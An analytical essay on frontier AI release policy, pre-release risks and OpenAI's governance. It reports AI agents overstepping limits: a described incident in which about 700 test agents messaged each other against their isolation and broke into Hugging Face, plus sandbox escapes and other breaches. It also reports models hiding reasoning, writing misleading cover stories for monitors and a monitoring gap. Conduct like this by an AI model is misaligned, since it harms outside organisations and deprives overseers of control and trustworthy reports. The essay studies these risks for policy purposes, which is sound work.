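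Delaying a release by some months can be worthwhile, especially if defenders use the time. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites estimates that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by six months to a year. Rivals may also copy a developer's restraint. In 2019, Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI released their own models in stages, much as OpenAI had. But these were research groups with little revenue at risk, and that summer Nvidia trained a version of GPT-2 more than five times the size of the original.

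### What withholding costs defenders and users

A model that finds software flaws helps the people who repair them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues that developers often base access decisions on harmful uses, without systematically asking whether defenders could safely adopt the capability, and so needlessly deprive some organisations of useful tools. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that banks, hospitals and utilities stay vulnerable while they wait for access, and that attackers keep working in the meantime.

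Giving defenders the model first is meant to avoid this problem. The best evidence so far is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which examines what happened when Anthropic gave a small group of large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. Compared with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which had no access, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and vendors took no longer than before to fix them. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds.

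That last figure sounds better than it is, because the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 disclosed flaws, the share is 1.4%. If disclosures rise to 2,500 and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to about 0.6%. The study is good evidence that the extra disclosures didn't help attackers, but weaker evidence that attacks declined. Mosk also can't see whether users installed the repairs. Anthropic chose the firms, and the comparison firms work under different disclosure rules.

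The restriction also had drawbacks. Independent researchers, who earn rewards for reporting flaws, had no access to the model. Those who had worked only on software from the firms with access reported 57% fewer flaws in it and moved to other companies' code. Firms outside the programme fell behind in finding their own flaws. The study doesn't compare early access with a general release, so it can't show that withholding the model from everyone else was the better policy.

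A head start helps only if defenders use it in time. In Commey's model, the chance that a defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before general release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the defender's speed of deployment, λ is the attackers' rate of finding substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start works 11% of the time, and extending it forever would hardly help. If defenders need about five months and attackers just over a year, it works 70% of the time.

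Many defenders are slow to use these tools. IAPS's *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* points out that the tools demand expertise and money that many operators of critical services lack. A 2026 Lawfare article similarly complains that neither Anthropic, with its small group, nor OpenAI, with its wider tiers, had a concrete plan for turning access into protection for the organisations that need it most. Gans's *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that legal liability determines how much effort a defender such as a bank puts into using its head start. More liability isn't always better, because an attacker who expects the defender to make repairs will act sooner. A good release decision may therefore achieve little without money, skills and incentives that the lab doesn't control.

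### When only cautious companies act on the research

More troublingly, the release argument implies that better safety research could leave the leading lab more reckless than it would otherwise have been, if companies differ in how readily they act on that research. *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* argues that, without regulation, labs can choose whether to use safety research ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Cautious labs adopt the new tests and safeguards and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them and pull further ahead, because more capable labs also improve faster.

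Safety research could raise the average risk per release if the cautious companies that use it slow down and make a much smaller share of releases. In an invented example, each release carries a 2% risk if the company acts on none of its findings. A cautious company acts on 90% of its findings and a reckless one on 10%, and research raises the share of flaws that both detect from 0.6 to 0.8. The cautious company's risk per release falls from 0.92% to 0.56%, while the reckless company's falls only from 1.88% to 1.84%. If each makes half of all releases, the average risk falls from 1.40% to 1.20%. The average would rise only if the cautious company slowed down so much that its share of releases fell from half to below about 34%.

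A loss that large is possible in a close race, particularly if the leading lab uses its own models to build their successors. It is less likely when safeguards are a small burden or when customers value them, and InstructGPT showed that an alignment method can win customers. So the argument applies mainly to burdensome safeguards, such as long delays and tests that can block a launch. Unlike more research, a binding rule on those would make the reckless company act on its findings and put the cautious one at less of a competitive disadvantage for doing so.

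## The case that decisions before release matter more

Some researchers think decisions made before release matter more than the release decision itself. They argue that a model can cause serious harm while a company trains it, tests it or uses it internally, and that it can speed up work on the next model even if no customer ever sees it. A binding rule on launches would not prevent harm that occurs before a launch.

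METR set out much of this case in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). Thieves can steal an unreleased AI model, insiders can misuse it, and the model itself can act on goals that nobody intended. Testing just before release, which makes sense for products that mainly endanger their buyers, can therefore come too late. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo, Sastry and colleagues, 2025) added that a company could automate its own research out of public view. Progress might then outrun oversight, or give a small group a great deal of power. By 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was describing risks during development as a present problem.

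The companies' rules had been slower to change. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) set thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber, and self-improvement capabilities. It put long-range autonomy, undermining safeguards, and deliberate underperformance in a separate research category for dangers that did not yet meet its criteria for thresholds. These three abilities are among those that matter most when a model is used inside the company.

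### How an unreleased model can do harm

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without the filters and monitors that a public version would have, and the company can't switch the copy off. The weights become worth stealing during training, well before anyone decides on release. Withholding the model leaves them on the company's servers, where they can still be stolen. To reduce the risk, the company has to secure the weights, delete them or not train the model.

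A model can also do harm by taking unauthorised actions, even when no person involved is malicious. In training and testing, the company gives an agent a task, some tools and a score, and confines it to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. If the sandbox has a gap and something outside would help with the task, a capable agent may find the gap and use it. In internal deployment, the company gives the model access to real systems, so a mistake or bad decision can do damage even if the model never escapes a sandbox.

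Monitoring should catch much of this, but it has gaps too. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

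Recursive self-improvement works more slowly. Suppose a company takes six months to build a model, and each new model helps staff build the next in a quarter less time. The next three models take about 4.5, 3.4 and 2.5 months. A safety team that needs four months to examine each model can keep up at first, but falls behind once a model takes only 3.4 months to build. Withholding a model from customers doesn't slow this process if staff keep using it, except by leaving the company less revenue to spend on computing power.

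These numbers are invented, but METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that the mechanism is real. OpenAI has warned that without enough safeguards, AI could advance faster than people can understand or supervise, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*.

### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of harm before release is the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, which OpenAI's agents carried out while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity abilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents reached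 Hugging Face's data processing systems, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

METR concluded that the agents seemed to have carried out the attack mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. If so, they broke into another company's systems as a by-product of trying to do well on the test.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI established only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The delay is at least as worrying as the escape, because a company can't decide to stop something it doesn't know is happening. OpenAI later concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models, and it now monitors all internal deployments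 that use tools.

The incident complicates the release argument. To make a well-informed release decision, a company has to test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks by having it attempt them. If containment is weak, more thorough testing increases the risk before release.

Other companies soon disclosed similar breaches during tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May, and Meta said its Muse model had breached one. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. California has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

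None of these incidents is known to have caused a catastrophe, and the notified organisations did not necessarily suffer serious damage. The incidents are good evidence that models can harm outsiders before release, but they provide little evidence of how large that harm will be compared with the harm from misuse after release.

### What the companies stopped or delayed

When OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August, its public account focused on the length of the pause rather than on a test the company had to pass before restarting. Anthropic then disclosed its own pause. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, one of them during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute.

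OpenAI's September pause was broader. After a research model escaped on 20 September, the company stopped training and testing its most capable models and running them with tools. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026).

OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses. It reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while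 hiding from its monitors, though a harder one may remain.

OpenAI set the condition for restarting and judged that it had met that condition. It described the restart publicly on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened.

On 28 September, while training was still paused, OpenAI published its proposal for safety cases during training. Under such a rule, each frontier reinforcement learning run would have to wait until its documentation was good enough. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the safeguards that the documentation would cover:

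- agents and human reviewers check training tasks, so that training doesn't reward cheating;
- the company tracks how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and stops if this passes a set level;
- automated graders can't see a model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it;
- a serious alert automatically pauses the run and pages a member of staff.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow them fully and still give the finished model wide access to its own systems. OpenAI partly addressed this in November, when it described requiring one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release.

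Anthropic's delay comes at an earlier stage. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Anthropic has not published a measure of how much progress would be enough.

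Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. He called six weeks "substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Delaying pretraining postpones every danger the new model might bring but does not affect models Anthropic already has. Those models require other measures, such as the 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research.

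OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra kept that version from customers but did not stop development. Astra wasn't one of the models the company paused in September. OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through further reinforcement learning and build later versions from it, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### Pachocki's proposal for common limits

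A company that pauses alone may lose ground to its rivals. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November, Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to train past a shared limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He suggested a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as one milestone.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it didn't see in training. For N tokens, it is

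e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave three such tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, measured on its own internal code. The second column below assumes natural logarithms and converts each score into a typical probability (the geometric mean) for the correct token:

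| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive written reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further major capabilities, so far unknown |

Pachocki argues that pretraining creates most of a model's latent ability, which later training and prompting draw out. Benchmarks go out of date as models improve, while OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years. Perplexity also works as a measure whether people or AI systems do the research. This matters to him because he thinks AI could produce an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and he doubts that alignment and monitoring would keep up.

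A company can also measure perplexity during pretraining, early enough to act before it gives the model tools or lets staff use it. Many dangerous-capability tests require a model that can already follow instructions and work as an agent.

But Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which capabilities would appear at which score. Any limit would therefore mark a point beyond which surprises seem likely, rather than a known danger.

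A greater weakness is that perplexity does not measure progress made after pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. During that time, the company turned chatbots into reasoning models that were far better at mathematics and programming. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Pachocki concedes that written reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

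Perplexity also can't distinguish a well-behaved model from a badly behaved one built on the same base. If OpenAI reuses GPT-6.1 Astra's base model, as it hoped to, a model it judged unfit for release and a later one it is willing to sell would have the same perplexity score. How much harm either could do also depends on its access to other systems and how closely the company monitors it.

Comparing scores across companies is harder still because, as Lambert notes in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, changing the vocabulary is enough to lower a model's perplexity. Suppose two models give the same passage the same overall probability, whose negative logarithm is 6. If one model divides the passage into six tokens and the other into eight, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 0.75, although they predicted the passage equally well. Measuring the score per byte of text would solve this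 problem, but the companies would still need common test data. Microsoft has reported a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base, but Microsoft uses the same vocabulary as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data.

A fixed series of limits could also be misleading. Language is never completely predictable, so there is a lowest perplexity a model could reach, but nobody knows what it is. As models approach it, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to correspond to larger leaps in intelligence, so a step of 0.05 that was fairly safe at one level might be too large at the next.

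Pachocki didn't propose a number or date for the first limit, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. He also didn't specify how companies would measure the safety milestone or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). On 30 November, Altman and Brockman added that the first threshold should depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. They cited the competitive disadvantage from OpenAI's September pause as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

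Perplexity looks useful as a warning that new abilities may be on the way. But if it were the only limit on training, companies could easily get around it, even unintentionally, by putting more effort into reinforcement learning. Much would depend on the "other measurements", which the companies have yet to agree on.

### Staff who doubt that the newest models can be released

Some people inside the companies think a release decision can no longer solve the problem. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies' most powerful internal models can be released safely. The article is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the internal debates.

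According to these sources, the unreleased models are far more powerful than those on sale, and staff have found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge feared the companies would choose profit over safety.

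Outsiders can't check most of this. Mills has enough sources that the account is unlikely to be one person's grievance, but alarmed people may be more willing to talk to a reporter, so the sample can't show how common the view is. Some of the account fits published evidence, such as OpenAI's figures on how much harder Astra is to monitor. The claim that the newest models may be impossible to control goes further than anything either company has said in public.

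The debate in the sources is mainly over whether companies should stop releasing frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use, or stop training new ones. Some people favour a version of the first option in which the most capable models stay inside the company and outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. People also disagree about whether a technical solution is likely, with some expecting one and others saying that training should stop altogether.

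Keeping a model internal would prevent customers from misusing it, but the model could still be stolen or act without authorisation. The company would also keep its research advantage and could use the model to build a more capable successor. The public would lose the use of the model and might learn less about its dangers, because companies usually publish system cards at release.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills much the same: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson said that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes its own use of models, and that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Neither spokesperson, as quoted, said whether the companies' newest models can be released safely.

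Stopping training would deal with more of the risk, but Amodei rejects it as "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The employees who want to halt training presumably think the evidence already suggests that companies can't build it safely, so they disagree with him mainly about whether safe development is still possible.

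### How much of the release argument survives

The earlier invented example, in which acting on every finding lowered the risk per release from 1.7% to 0.8%, left out the risk of harm before release. If that risk is 0.3%, acting on every finding reduces the total risk from 2.0% to 1.1%, a cut of 45%. If it is 3%, the total falls from 4.7% to 3.8%, a cut of only 19%.

Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, but release decisions can remove a smaller share of the risk as companies give more capable models more internal work and access. The argument that release decisions matter more is therefore weakest for a lab that uses its best models to build their successors. It remains strong for misuse by customers, especially of open-weight models.

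The premise that a safety finding helps only if someone acts on it applies to training as much as to release. Someone had to stop the runs at OpenAI in September and accept the consequences. To this extent, the incidents of 2026 move the important decision from release to training, but the argument for why it matters stays the same.

Investors' reaction to one delay weakens the premise that acting on a finding costs a company most at release. OpenAI complained that an 11-day halt hurt it competitively, and Amodei called a six-week delay a significant concession. But Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay, according to ABC News. Other news may explain the rise, but investors evidently didn't see the delay as a disaster.

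Before pretraining, a company knows little about what the finished model will be able to do, so it has to choose between an expensive delay and a risk it can't yet measure. It can test the model before release, but if it always waits for those results, it will already have run the risk that the model is stolen or escapes. Stopping at every suspicion, however, would delay many harmless models.

Earlier decisions are also harder for outsiders to see, as OpenAI's late account of its restart showed. If these decisions matter more than release, it matters more who inside the company has authority to make them.

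## Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive makes the final decision to release a model. An internal safety group advises him, and a committee of outside directors can stop the release. These powers come from two documents that don't fully match: the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself, and an agreement it signed with California's attorney general in October 2025.

### The path of a release on paper

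Version 2 of the framework dates from April 2025 and was still in force when OpenAI released Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI announced it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the highest thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The framework deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A release goes through seven steps:

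1. Staff establish whether the framework covers the launch. It covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, internal AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, and major changes to an existing model, such as publishing its weights. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, settles unclear cases.
2. Staff run automated tests for dangerous capabilities, compare the results with warning scores set in advance, and write them up in a Capabilities Report.
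3. The group reads the report. It can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outsiders.
4. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that each safeguard works, and the risk that remains.
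5. The group recommends the launch, asks for more evidence, or proposes stronger safeguards or a narrower release.
6. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the decision. He can accept the remaining risk.
7. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The board can reverse the decision or order a different course.

The Safety Advisory Group can't block a launch. OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Leadership can also act without consulting the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

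Suppose the group finds that a model's filters miss too many attempts at cyberattacks and recommends a two-month delay. The chief executive could reject the recommendation and launch the model the next day. But OpenAI commits to recording the group's decisions and reasons, so a director who wanted to reverse the launch could find out what the group had advised. Employees can also request a summary unless the material is highly sensitive.

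Two facts support the conclusion of *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025). The chief executive has the final say, and the framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions.

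OpenAI wrote the framework for capabilities that nobody had yet seen, so somebody had to have discretion in applying it. But the company could have given that discretion to someone with less to gain from a launch.

### What the 2026 framework adds

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It is broader than the Preparedness Framework in some respects. It applies to risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a much lower threshold than the Preparedness Framework's "severe harm". It also covers harmful manipulation, while the Preparedness Framework leaves persuasion to other company policies.

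It is narrower in other respects. It covers released models, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. It also omits the older rule that OpenAI must halt development of a model with critical capabilities until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old Preparedness Framework. It worries that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the new framework but not for breaking the stronger promises in the old one. OpenAI replies that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. "Watered-down" is also too sweeping, because the new framework sets a lower bar for harm. But the coalition is right about internal use, which the new framework covers less fully and where the incidents of 2026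 happened.

The new framework changes little about who decides. It refers readers to the decision rules in the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs releases. The Safety and Security Committee sees important changes to the new framework, as does the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which oversees these risks for EU purposes.

### The attorneys general and the power to halt a release

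OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later ran its business through a for-profit subsidiary. In October 2025, it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to the change but set conditions.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the Safety and Security Committee under the nonprofit and requires a contract giving it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can demand safeguards and halt a release, even when the model is below the thresholds that would normally prevent one. On these questions, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence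 benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests.

Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's original proposal but still contrary to the charitable mission in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025).

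The agreement goes further than the Preparedness Framework, which gives the power of reversal to the full board and describes the committee's role as oversight. Taken together, the two documents divide authority as follows:

| Who | Chosen by | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Recommends, but can't block |
| Chief executive or his designee | The company's board | Approves or rejects the launch |
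| Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Can demand safeguards or halt the release |
| The nonprofit's board | Its existing members | Can reverse leadership's decision, and can replace the company's directors |

The agreement specifically allows the committee to halt a release, but it doesn't mention halting training. It does give the committee oversight of "model development", so the committee could probably demand a pause in training as a safeguard, though OpenAI could dispute how far that authority goes.

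OpenAI also has not published the contract that creates the approval right or explained what it counts as "safety and security". The company may need the committee's consent before each major launch, or the committee may only be able to object to launches it hears about. If the committee doesn't respond, the launch is held up in the first case and goes ahead in the second.

### Who sits on the committee

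When OpenAI formed its safety committee in May 2024, Altman led it with the directors Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. As chief executive, he was therefore helping to lead the body that would review his own decisions.

That arrangement lasted less than four months. In September, according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the company made the committee an independent board committee without Altman. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general.

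Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined in September 2026. He led OpenAI's work on aligning language models until 2021, so he knows the subject and the company well. His old ties to OpenAI may make him less impartial, but he is harder to mislead with a weak safety test.

Kolter has the most formal independence. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he may attend the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. In its September 2026 update, Not For Private Gain found that every other nonprofit director also sat on the company's board. Altman sits on both boards, so he is a member of the body that can reverse his decisions.

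A director with both roles may approve a revenue plan in one meeting and, in the next, consider whether to delay the model that the plan depends on. These directors must take annual training on their duties. The rule that they may consider only the mission on safety questions should help, but nobody can easily check what a director considered when she voted.

The attorneys general wanted more separation between the two boards. OpenAI had until late October 2026 to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who served only on the nonprofit's board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). When Not For Private Gain published its update, OpenAI had not named the second of these directors. It had added two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

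Christiano would meet Delaware's condition if he served only on the nonprofit's board. California's version is harder for a newcomer to satisfy, because the agreement was signed in 2025 and refers to a "current" director.

The committee's dependence on management for information may matter more than overlapping board seats. Its members are part-time, and company leaders brief them on the safety tests for major releases. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. A committee without its own analysts can question the reports it receives but will struggle to discover what they left out.

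### GPT-4 and the missing approvals

OpenAI's directors had already run into this problem in 2022. The company and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's most capable models before either company released them.

In late 2022, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4, Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in March 2025. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. Hagey also reported that Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval. OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after an OpenAI board meeting.

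Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had already described the test in India to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in it, then acknowledged that some results came from an early version of the model.

The companies didn't always wait for the body with the power to approve releases to do so. OpenAI's directors learned this through one member's persistence and a chance conversation. The current committee has stronger legal rights to information, but it still has to know what to ask for.

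### The board removes Altman, and he returns

On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors (Toner, D'Angelo, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley) removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and of the four directors who had removed him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

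People still dispute how much Altman's removal had to do with safety. Toner said in a podcast interview in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so the board found it basically impossible to know how well they worked. Taylor, by then the board's chair, replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to the matter. He pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which concluded that the old board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development.

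These accounts can be reconciled. The directors may not have thought any particular product was dangerous, but if they couldn't trust what the chief executive told them about safety checks, they couldn't do their part in those checks.

The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but it couldn't keep him out because the employees and Microsoft didn't accept the decision, and the company was worth little without them. Delaying a model would affect everyone much less than losing a chief executive, so a similar revolt is unlikely. Still, a director who remembers 2023 might hesitate to oppose management.

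A month later, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023) reported that directors could hold back a model even if the company's leadership considered it safe.

### GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was an early test of the new framework. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety team's testing into about a week and had planned the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

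Both sides agreed that staff had completed the tests, but a fixed launch date limits what the Safety Advisory Group can do in practice. Under the current rules, the group can ask for a deeper study of a worrying result, which takes far longer than a week if it includes laboratory trials. When the company has already announced a launch, asking for such a study amounts to asking the chief executive to cancel the launch. The board's committee could not have helped with GPT-4o, because OpenAI formed it two weeks after the release.

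It was unclear whether the rules applied to GPT-4.1 at all. OpenAI released the model to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that it would not get one because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April.

OpenAI may well have been right about the risk of GPT-4.1. Two days after releasing it, the company released o3, a stronger reasoning model, with a system card. But when OpenAI decides which of its models count as "frontier", it also decides which ones require the fullest scrutiny. The framework lets the Safety Advisory Group settle unclear cases, and the leadership that wants the launch appoints the group's members. GPT-4.1 had no system card where outsiders could look for evidence, so they had to take OpenAI's word.

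### GPT-6 Astra: Critical, then released

Astra was the hardest test of the framework so far. A model reaches the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, important systems and develop ways to exploit them. It also reaches the threshold if, again without human help, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

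On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out that a model had reached the critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI based this finding on internal tests from the previous few days and on expert assessments. It isolated testing environments, restricted the model's tools and network access, and strengthened protection of the model's weights.

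More tests followed, and on 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, the first it had given any model. It began releasing the model two days later, and the Safety and Security Committee had reportedly cleared the release.

The Preparedness Framework names three grounds for believing that malicious users won't cause severe harm with a model: it reliably refuses to help them, monitors catch them in time, or only trustworthy people have access. OpenAI used all three for Astra. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*, the company made Astra less willing to comply with harmful cyber requests and planned to monitor it for signs that it had broken through its safeguards. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president who oversees safety, acknowledged that the measures might sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. OpenAI also limited access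 to the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers.

It is less clear whether OpenAI followed its own rules. If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, the framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. The April 2025 version contains no such standard, though OpenAI wrote then that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

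Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised its safeguards for Astra when it should have applied a standard written beforehand. The coalition gives OpenAI some credit for announcing new safeguards and a revision of the framework, but argues that the revision should have come before a serious incident.

OpenAI has a reasonable answer to part of this. The framework doesn't require the company to specify the safeguards in any particular place, and the announcement of 7 August listed them. The company also halted the work that fell short of them. Its answer is weaker on what those safeguards had to achieve, because a list of measures doesn't specify how strong each must be. The Safety Advisory Group therefore had no published Critical standard for judging them, and its members had to rely more on their own judgement for Astra than for less dangerous models.

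OpenAI hasn't said who approved the release. Its announcements use "we", and the officials who explained the decision to reporters, Glaese and Saachi Jain, did not claim to have made it. Under the framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had chosen. The company has not published the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, any dissent, or the terms on which the committee cleared the model. The committee could have studied the evidence for days and asked for changes, or heard a short briefing and raised no objection.

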